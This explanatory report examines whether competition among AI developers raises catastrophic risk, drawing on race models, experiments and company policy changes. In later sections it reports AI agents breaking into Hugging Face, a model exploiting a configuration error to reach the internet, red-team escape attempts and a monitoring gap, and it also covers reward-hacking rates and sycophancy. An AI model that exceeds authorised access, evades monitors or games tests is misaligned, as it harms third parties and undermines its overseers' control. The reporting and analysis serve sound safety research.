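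Two developers are the worst case when π is at most 1, but a single developer is safer than any larger number because the pressure is zero when N = 1. This is partly because a higher x in the model only helps to beat a rival, while a real monopolist would also want a stronger product to sell. A monopoly would also bring the danger of concentrated power.

The benefit of extra rivals also shrinks when an advantage is decisive. Polborn's formula considers only whether a developer would gain from a small increase in x, and with more than two developers, a large increase can be worthwhile when a small one isn't. At α = 30 and π = 0.1, the formula gives a risk of 42% for two developers and 32% for five. But at 32%, one of the five could raise its x by 7%, win about two-thirds of the time and be better off. The lowest risk at which no developer would gain from such an increase is about 38%.

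Maximum recklessness by every developer is also always an equilibrium, because one developer's restraint makes no difference when its rivals show none. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, arguing that players would naturally settle there, which is more plausible with two developers than with twenty.

### When teams copy the winners

Developers may not calculate so carefully, and may instead imitate whoever is doing well. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race on that basis in *To regulate or not*. Safe teams spend resources on precautions in every round, while unsafe teams spend none and move s times as fast. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p.

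Suppose the race is short, so that the prize dwarfs any income along the way. A safe team then earns something only if all N teams are safe, in which case it gets 1/N of the prize. If there is one unsafe team, it takes the whole prize, if there are two they take half each, and so on. Counting each possible mix of teams once, the total for safe behaviour is 1/N, and the total for unsafe behaviour is (1 − p)s(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). The s is there because unsafe teams finish sooner and so earn more per round. Safe behaviour is the more likely to spread only if its total is higher, which means

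p > 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, imitation leads teams to be safe only when p is above 78% for two teams, or above 94% for five. Yet all the teams would be better off being safe whenever p is above 33%, however many there are. Between 33% and the higher threshold, imitation leads them to be unsafe even though this leaves them all worse off, and adding teams widens that range.

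Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. If each team independently had a 10% chance of being unsafe, 19% of pairs and 41% of groups of five would include at least one unsafe team.

It also explains much of the disagreement with Polborn. He holds the most reckless developer's π fixed while adding others. But if newcomers vary at random, the most reckless of five developers will usually be more reckless than the most reckless of two. Adding developers then tends to raise the highest π, and his model can also show the risk rising.

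In the basic version of the evolutionary model, a setback hurts only the unsafe team, which seems unrealistic for catastrophes. Han and colleagues therefore let a setback wipe out careful rivals' earnings too. The thresholds for a short race stayed the same, because a careful team racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has few other earnings to wipe out.

More competitors can also make precautions harder to afford in a long race, where revenue along the way matters more than the final prize. The teams share a fixed market, but each must pay for its own precautions. If the market is worth 6 per round and precautions cost each team 1, they take a third of each team's revenue when there are two teams and five-sixths when there are five. With these numbers, if nobody detects unsafe work, two teams as a group gain from being safe only when p is above 33%, and five teams only when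 p is above 83%.

These results assume that every team competes with and imitates every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put simulated teams on networks instead. On a square grid, where each team dealt with four neighbours, unsafe behaviour was about as common as in the earlier results. On networks where a few teams had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour was less common for nearly every combination of speed and risk. Connections in the AI field as a whole are unequal in roughly this way. But the three leading developers all compete directly with one another, so the original assumption may suit them better.

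### Leaders, laggards and ties

A newcomer may join near the front or years behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that start with different levels of knowledge and learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the strongest version of the technology it knows how to build, or, if it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can use the technology without any risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

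If one state is a level ahead, the state behind can build only a weak AI system and doesn't yet know how to make it safe. If it catches up, it can build a system of the same strength with less risk. Whether catching up makes the race safer depends on what that state would have done while it was behind.

Within a certain range of risks, whether a tie or a gap between two states is more dangerous depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that using the weak version ends the contest. When this product is very small (at most 0.02 if the cautious version has a 1% risk of disaster), both states wait until the technology is safe. When it is somewhat larger, the state behind waits until it has caught up and then uses the technology, so a tie is more dangerous. When it is large, the state behind gambles immediately, so a gap is more dangerous.

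The same pattern holds with three states. One leader and two laggards are the safest arrangement if enmity is low or the weak version works badly. A three-way tie is safest if enmity is high and the weak version works well. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. So a newcomer's effect on risk depends partly on whether it joins the leaders or the laggards.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conjecture that adding rivals would raise the risk if states could no longer keep secrets from one another, but they leave the question for further study. They reason that two evenly matched states may each hold off in the hope of winning later with a safe technology, and that this hope weakens as more rivals join.

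In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a trailing firm does no harm by rushing. The trailing firm always races, even when the firms keep pace with safety research. Measuring danger this way makes sense if weaker systems are safe because they are weak. It makes less sense if a trailing firm can cause a disaster with a system that is weaker than the leader's but more carelessly built.

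Some companies that are behind also have little to lose. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race game to more companies. In this game, unsafe choices add to the risk of a setback, but only the winner can suffer one. A company that expects to lose therefore risks almost nothing by being unsafe, and when more companies compete, more of them can expect to lose.

Safety research can also lead competitors to take more risk. In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the strongest version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states use it at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the state behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the cautious version. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. This is less likely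 at high enmity, because hostile states may already be using their strongest versions, and making those safer reduces the risk directly.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about extra rivals than Polborn's earlier work. It studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

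In a hypothetical industry with 100 researchers, a single firm might assign 40 to speed and 60 to safety. If five firms had 20 researchers each and felt more pressure to come first, each might assign 14 to speed and six to safety, for an industry total of 70 and 30. If the firms didn't share their findings, each system would also benefit from the work of only six safety researchers instead of 60.

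The two conclusions differ because the models rest on different assumptions about restraint. In Polborn's earlier model, restraint carries no direct penalty and newcomers don't reduce anyone's resources. In the later model, speed and safety both draw on a fixed pool of resources. Real newcomers compete for researchers and computer chips, but they often bring new money, so the total pool may grow. The assumption of a fixed pool fits best when a large developer splits up or when chips are in short supply.

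Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar argument about shared danger and reports that it also holds for more than two players.

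Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also lower the risk, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it raises the risk once the market exceeds the critical size. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, instead of simply taxing or restricting resources.

The finding that extra firms add danger has an important exception. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could improve the outcome and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. A firm that committed to slower development would have a similar effect if its rivals believed the commitment, since they should then slow down too. But a newcomer that promised caution and then raced would be one more firm drawing on the same resources.

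The table sorts these assumptions by what extra rivals do to the risk.

| Assumption | Effect of extra rivals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Projects fail independently and nobody can stop a failure | Harmful | Each adds its own chance of disaster |
| Projects share all their flaws and don't react to one another | Harmless | They fail together or not at all |
| Other systems stop nine failures in ten | Helpful compared with a lone project, up to about ten projects | The first rival provides a defence, and later ones add risk |
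| The least restrained developer sets the risk, and its π is at most 1 and doesn't change | Helpful beyond two developers | A small advantage is less likely to decide the contest (Polborn) |
| The newcomer is much more reckless than the others | Usually harmful | The others match it (Polborn) |
| The race is short and teams copy the winners | Harmful | A larger group more often contains an unsafe team (Han and colleagues) |
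| Firms divide a fixed pool of resources | Harmful | They shift resources from safety to speed (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) |
| The newcomer is a public project that puts safety first | Sometimes helpful | Private firms may become more cautious (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) |

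## What people and companies have done under competitive pressure

Race models reach different conclusions about competition largely because they are based on different assumptions about how developers behave, and there is little direct evidence about that behavior. Researchers have put people into a simplified AI race, and another team has put language models into the same game. There is also a record, mostly from 2026, of AI companies weakening their promises and holding back training runs and releases.

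### People in a simulated race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them, with each person acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth one step forward, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. If the rival moved safely, an unsafe move earned 2.4 units and a safe move earned 1; if the rival moved unsafely, they earned 2 and 0.6. Races lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them.

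Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which a player was unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who was unsafe in every round.

The table gives a player's expected earnings under these rules in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
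|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, then safe | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe once, then unsafe | Always unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

A player who makes a single unsafe move wins the race against one who makes none, and can expect to earn well even at the highest risk level. But if both players always choose unsafe moves at the 90% risk level, each can expect to earn almost nothing. A player facing such a rival would do better to finish half a step behind, because the loser keeps their smaller earnings and can't suffer a setback.

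Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held up. People were unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their choice of gamble had almost no relation to their moves. The researchers added the 10% group later, and people in it played unsafe somewhat more often than the others, so players didn't ignore the risk altogether. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the test statistics and the regressions agree on the direction.)

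The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for other patterns. The strongest was that players imitated their rivals. If a player had just moved safely and the rival unsafely, the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high as when both had moved safely. That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe move to about 65%.

Falling behind affected players' choices less than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often mainly after rounds in which both sides had been safe, and this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in the fullest version of the analysis. In the simpler versions, players who were ahead chose unsafe moves slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. Players who were behind also had a reason to choose unsafe moves even if they felt no fear, since those moves paid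 more and losers couldn't suffer a setback.

The evidence for imitation is stronger, but it also weakens under a different method. Two reckless people who happen to be paired can look as if they are copying each other. When the analysis accounts for each pair's general level of recklessness, the estimated effect of the rival's last move falls by about half and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han treat these patterns as associations, which don't prove that one move caused the next.

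In the experiment, each player's recklessness endangered only that player. Developers may have more reason to gamble, because much of the harm from an AI disaster could fall on others. But a shared disaster would also threaten the loser of the race, so a trailing developer might be more careful than a trailing player.

The experiment had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so the results show how people react to a competitor's moves but not how much of their unsafe play was due to competition. The participants, 44% of them South African and 11% Polish, were also playing a short online game, and may not have acted as company directors would, who have lawyers, regulators and staff to answer to.

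### Language models and wargames

In August 2026 a team that included both researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which seven language models played the two-player game. People had chosen the unsafe move 56% of the time over the first five rounds. Only GPT-5.4-nano came close to that average, at 54%. Three Google models chose the unsafe move more often, between 73% and 83% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, 17%.

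Models with similar averages could follow quite different rules. Claude Opus 5 almost always acted unsafely when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was 90%, responding to risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Sonnet 5 was more like the human players because its rival's last move was the best predictor of its own.

These rates don't reliably measure each model's caution, because they depended heavily on a short description in the prompt of how willing the executive in charge of the company was to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A safe move in this game also protects only the player's own winnings, so even a model that always played safe wouldn't have shown any concern for other people.

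Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate of unsafe behavior rose steadily with the number of companies, but the larger races also had different payoffs and longer prompts, so this is a poor test of whether extra rivals are dangerous. It also isn't clear how well language models follow the game. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

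Wargames let people play out a longer story in a richer setting. The best-known one about AI is Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, in which participants explore how AI might plausibly develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from the game through structured questioning of its three senior facilitators. People who have watched many games may notice things that a nine-round experiment can't produce, but the recollections of three facilitators are weaker evidence than a count of what players chose. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which could affect how participants play.

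### Pledges that companies weakened

Outsiders seldom see which options a company considered and rejected, so its decisions are harder to study than a player's moves, but written policies leave some record. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI and helped fund the race experiment, reviews these policies twice a year. According to its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

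The clearest example is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it didn't have those safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has also let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system.

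Competition is the most natural explanation for these conditions because they refer explicitly to competitors. Anthropic's condition also looks a lot like the 2013 race model with public information, in which the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

But a company that blames its rivals for dropping a promise may be using them as an excuse, when the promise had become burdensome for other reasons. Or it may sincerely believe that pausing alone would do no good, because a less careful developer would take its place. That belief would be correct in Polborn's model, where the least restrained developer determines the level of risk. Both explanations involve competition, but only the second would justify dropping the promise.

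Companies can weaken their promises without weakening their precautions. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and by August one of the four companies had paused some of its training anyway. The policies had not become weaker in every respect either. As legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The companies probably added much of the extra detail because of the law and the escape clauses because of competition. The reviewers still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

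Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, thinks that the capabilities race "has become more extreme" and that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the system of voluntary pledges is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

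The same four companies also used to ban military uses of their models, but they gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. It is less clear that competition caused this change. A company that refuses defence work may lose contracts to one that accepts it, but the customer is a government, which can also apply pressure in other ways. For example, Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* mentions that the Pentagon had recently banned the company over disagreements about AI safety.

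### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, described the attack the following month in an independent investigation. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

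OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted network access and extended its automatic monitoring to most work where models use tools. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

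The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, and OpenAI acknowledged that the precautions brought significant costs and delays to its research. Race models assume this trade-off between safety and speed. In this case, a leading developer accepted some loss of speed while its rivals carried on.

The incident explains the timing of the pause much better than competition does. Competition was intense both before and after July, whereas the pause came a few weeks after an embarrassing failure. Public pressure and fear of legal trouble may also have contributed, but they are hard to separate from the incident. OpenAI eventually informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any company in that position would have reason to look careful. Its safety framework also seems to have mattered, because the strictest controls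 applied to Astra once the company thought the model might be past the critical threshold.

In the same period, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The simpler explanation for these slowdowns is that each company was repairing its own security, though Fudenberg and Koh's models also allow for rivals that slow down because they see each other slowing down.

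OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra in early September. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company called it its "most aligned model", meaning aligned with what users intend. The Hugging Face attack had prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

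Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said the agents succeeded by finding unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, but hadn't found an easy way out that would have hidden their activity from its monitors. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

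When OpenAI announced that it was resuming frontier AI training, nobody outside the company had confirmed all the repairs. On 22 October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, published weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

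Competition may partly explain why the pauses were so short, though perhaps the repairs needed no more time. Pausing for 11 days tests a company's willingness to fall behind much less than stopping for good, which is the choice Fudenberg and Koh's firms face.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint because OpenAI gave up a product launch. The company had expected to release the model in October 2026. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the plan after internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and how the model handled tasks without proper authorisation. These tests came weeks after OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a test of staying within its authorised target. The new version may have behaved differently, or the broader set of tests may have found problems that the single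 test missed.

The test results were the immediate cause of OpenAI's decision to wait, but the company was also already under scrutiny for what its agents had done. It had a commercial reason to wait as well, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. The decision would be stronger evidence of how OpenAI behaves when safety and sales conflict if the fault had been invisible to customers or had made the model more useful to them.

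By December 2026, little of this restraint remained. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models two months earlier, and in November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a more capable successor to the shelved model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model reached the critical level for hacking and the high level for biology and chemistry. It was also the first public OpenAI model rated high for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

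### Restraint at a government's request

Some restricted releases that look like voluntary caution were partly due to the American government. In April 2026, Anthropic chose to give its new model Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations because it could expose weaknesses in computer security. NDTV reports that the government blocked the company from releasing the model to foreigners on 12 June, citing national security, and lifted the ban on 30 June.

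OpenAI also previewed GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before releasing it to the public on 9 July. The US government requested the limited preview because it wanted time to assess the model's abilities, according to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). This makes OpenAI's staged release weaker evidence of company restraint than the other staged release.

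The Mythos release in April is therefore the more informative case. Anthropic limited its sales before any order required it to, while OpenAI and Google were competing for the same customers. It may have wanted to prevent a wave of cyberattacks or to avoid blame for one. Either motive fits the argument that fear of a disaster can outweigh the rewards of speed, at least when the danger is close and people would know whom to blame.

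Government involvement increased over the rest of the year. In early December, the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator that could block dangerous models. One of the bills, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

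Companies were also accepting some outside supervision that no law required. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic had voluntarily taken several steps to accompany a second essay by Dario Amodei about slowing the pace of development, and that OpenAI had agreed to let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company. But with three bills before Congress, a company might take such steps partly to influence the law or prepare for it, so from late 2026 onwards it is hard to tell how much caution these companies would show if governments left them alone.

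### How outside reviewers rate the developers

Single cases can mislead because companies choose what to announce. The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies on the same 37 indicators. Seven experts graded each company on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

| Developer | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Plans for existential safety |
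|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not rated | F | 0.33 | F |

Four of the eight companies with two grades did worse in 2026, and only Meta did better. The declines could mean that competition was eroding precautions, or that reviewers had raised their standards as the models became more powerful. The reviewers weighted the indicators at their own discretion, so a change from C+ to C doesn't prove much by itself.

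The ranking fits less easily with a simple story about racing. The three leading companies have the most to gain from hurrying, yet they also have the three best grades. This resembles the version of the 2013 model in which strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. Wealth could also explain the pattern, because rich companies can hire large safety teams. But xAI is not poor, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

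The method also favours companies that publish a lot. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and four of the companies near the bottom (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit a developer of open models. A company could therefore get a low grade because it is secretive or has a different business model, as well as because it is careless. This objection applies less to the last column of the table, where even the companies that publish most did badly. The reviewers described the industry's attempts to control very advanced AI as "entirely inadequate".

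Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker with 17 tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. One test measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate suggests that OpenAI made some use of the extra time it had after shelving GPT-6.1.

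In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. Google's newest models did best, following the instructions in about 2% of cases within 15 attempts. An open-weight model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%. Google therefore ranks near the bottom on one test and at the top on the other, although with different models, so a single grade for a company can hide large differences in its results.

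All these developers compete in the same market, but their results differ enormously, so companies evidently have a lot of freedom in how they respond to any competitive pressure. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that publishing the comparison will start a "race to the top", which would require customers to care about the difference.

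## What customers and markets reward

Publishing safety scores can start a race to the top only if customers notice how models behave and choose accordingly. Competition for customers leads developers to train their models towards whatever keeps people buying, whereas a race to be first leads them to drop tests and safeguards without changing their aims for the model. Even a developer with plenty of time may therefore train its model towards something that sells well and does harm.

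### The commercial case for alignment

Rinehart (2026) takes the optimistic view that AI companies are racing towards more alignment, because the pressure to release new models gives them strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Rinehart makes this argument in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and disagrees with an audience member who said after a panel that the companies were racing to the bottom on safety.

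Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, uses Petri, an automated auditor, as his main example. One AI model holds realistic conversations with the model under test to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and other bad behaviour, and a second model scores the results. Leike says Petri gave Anthropic its first alignment measure on which it could steadily improve. Petri's scores showed misalignment falling substantially over 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress, but xAI was an exception.

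Buyers are a plausible link between competition and better scores, though Rinehart doesn't explain exactly how one leads to the other. A company that lets an AI agent edit its software wants the agent to follow instructions, stop when told to and admit when it has failed. If the agent doesn't, staff have to check everything it does, which removes much of the reason for buying it. Developers can therefore earn more from a reliable model, and tools that find faults before customers do are worth paying for.

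The trend in 2025 doesn't prove that competition caused the improvement. Many researchers at these companies would work on alignment even without competition, and xAI faced the same competition with a different result. Training against a test can also raise a model's score more than it improves the model's behaviour elsewhere. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become more capable, and three months after his article, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

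Rinehart also borrows an argument from Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote that societies often become safer by making mistakes and correcting them, because nobody can predict every danger. Markets are good at this when mistakes are small and easy to see, but less so when customers never find out about them or when the first serious one is a disaster.

### What buyers can observe

Buyers quickly notice when a model ignores an instruction, writes a program that crashes or refuses a harmless request. They are less likely to notice rare faults, or confident mistakes on subjects they don't know. If a model deletes an important file once in every 10,000 tasks, a customer who gives it 500 tasks has a 95% chance of never seeing this happen, and may reasonably conclude that the model is safe. The developer, with millions of tasks to look at, would see it often.

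Customers also can't test how a system would behave if it were capable enough to resist correction, so they have to rely on the developer or an outside evaluator.

Even a well-informed buyer may pay too little for safety if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, of which its owner would bear $1 million. A safer agent that halved the chance would save the owner an average of $5,000 a year and society as a whole $50,000. If the safer agent costs an extra $20,000 a year, the owner won't buy it, even though society would gain $30,000. If the law made the owner pay more than $4 million of the damage, the safer agent would be worth buying.

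Some customers want a model that helps them do harm. A scammer, for example, prefers one that writes convincing lies and doesn't refuse. Competition for such customers rewards developers who align their models with the user at the expense of human-compatible values.

### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social-media posts about news articles. They told the models to be truthful.

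For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, each of whom chose between the two. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

Both methods made the messages slightly more popular. In the best case, Qwen's social-media posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

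| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

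Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's social-media disinformation, which rose by 188.6%, or about three percentage points. Llama's social-media disinformation fell by 28.9%, but after training Llama still produced slightly more of it than Qwen.

The absolute rates matter because some of the relative increases start from a very low base. The study's best-known figures also combine results from different models. Its abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain came from Llama with text feedback, and the increases came from Qwen with the simpler training. For the same Llama model, disinformation rose by 26.2% and populist rhetoric by 8.5%. Counting populist rhetoric as misalignment is also debatable. El and Zou count it because it oversimplifies issues, erodes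 trust in institutions and divides people, but they accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

The false claims were often small. In one sales pitch, the untrained model left out the material of a watch case. After the simpler training, its pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it described the case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, the model trained with text feedback gave the death toll as 80, when the article reported at least 78.

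These inventions make sense because the simulated customers read only the two messages, and a specific detail could impress them whether or not it was true. Real customers can look up a product, return it or complain, and El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might punish false claims.

The models didn't win mainly by lying. With text feedback, Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of comparisons, but its rate of misrepresentation rose by only a third of a percentage point, about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024. El and Zou repeated this comparison with real people, who preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. So the training also made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but that doesn't show humans reward deception.

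The harm also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, income and education. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%.

*Moloch's Bargain* compares competing messages, and no developer in it gains or loses a customer, so it can't show whether competition between developers such as OpenAI and Google makes their models less honest. It comes closer to showing that when a business adapts a model to sell its products, the model can become better aligned with the seller, to the buyer's detriment.

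Developers can limit this. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. Developers of open-weight models have less control because users can retrain those models on their own computers.

### When users approve of flattery

A failed update at OpenAI is better evidence about real customers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the problem, *Sycophancy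 in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

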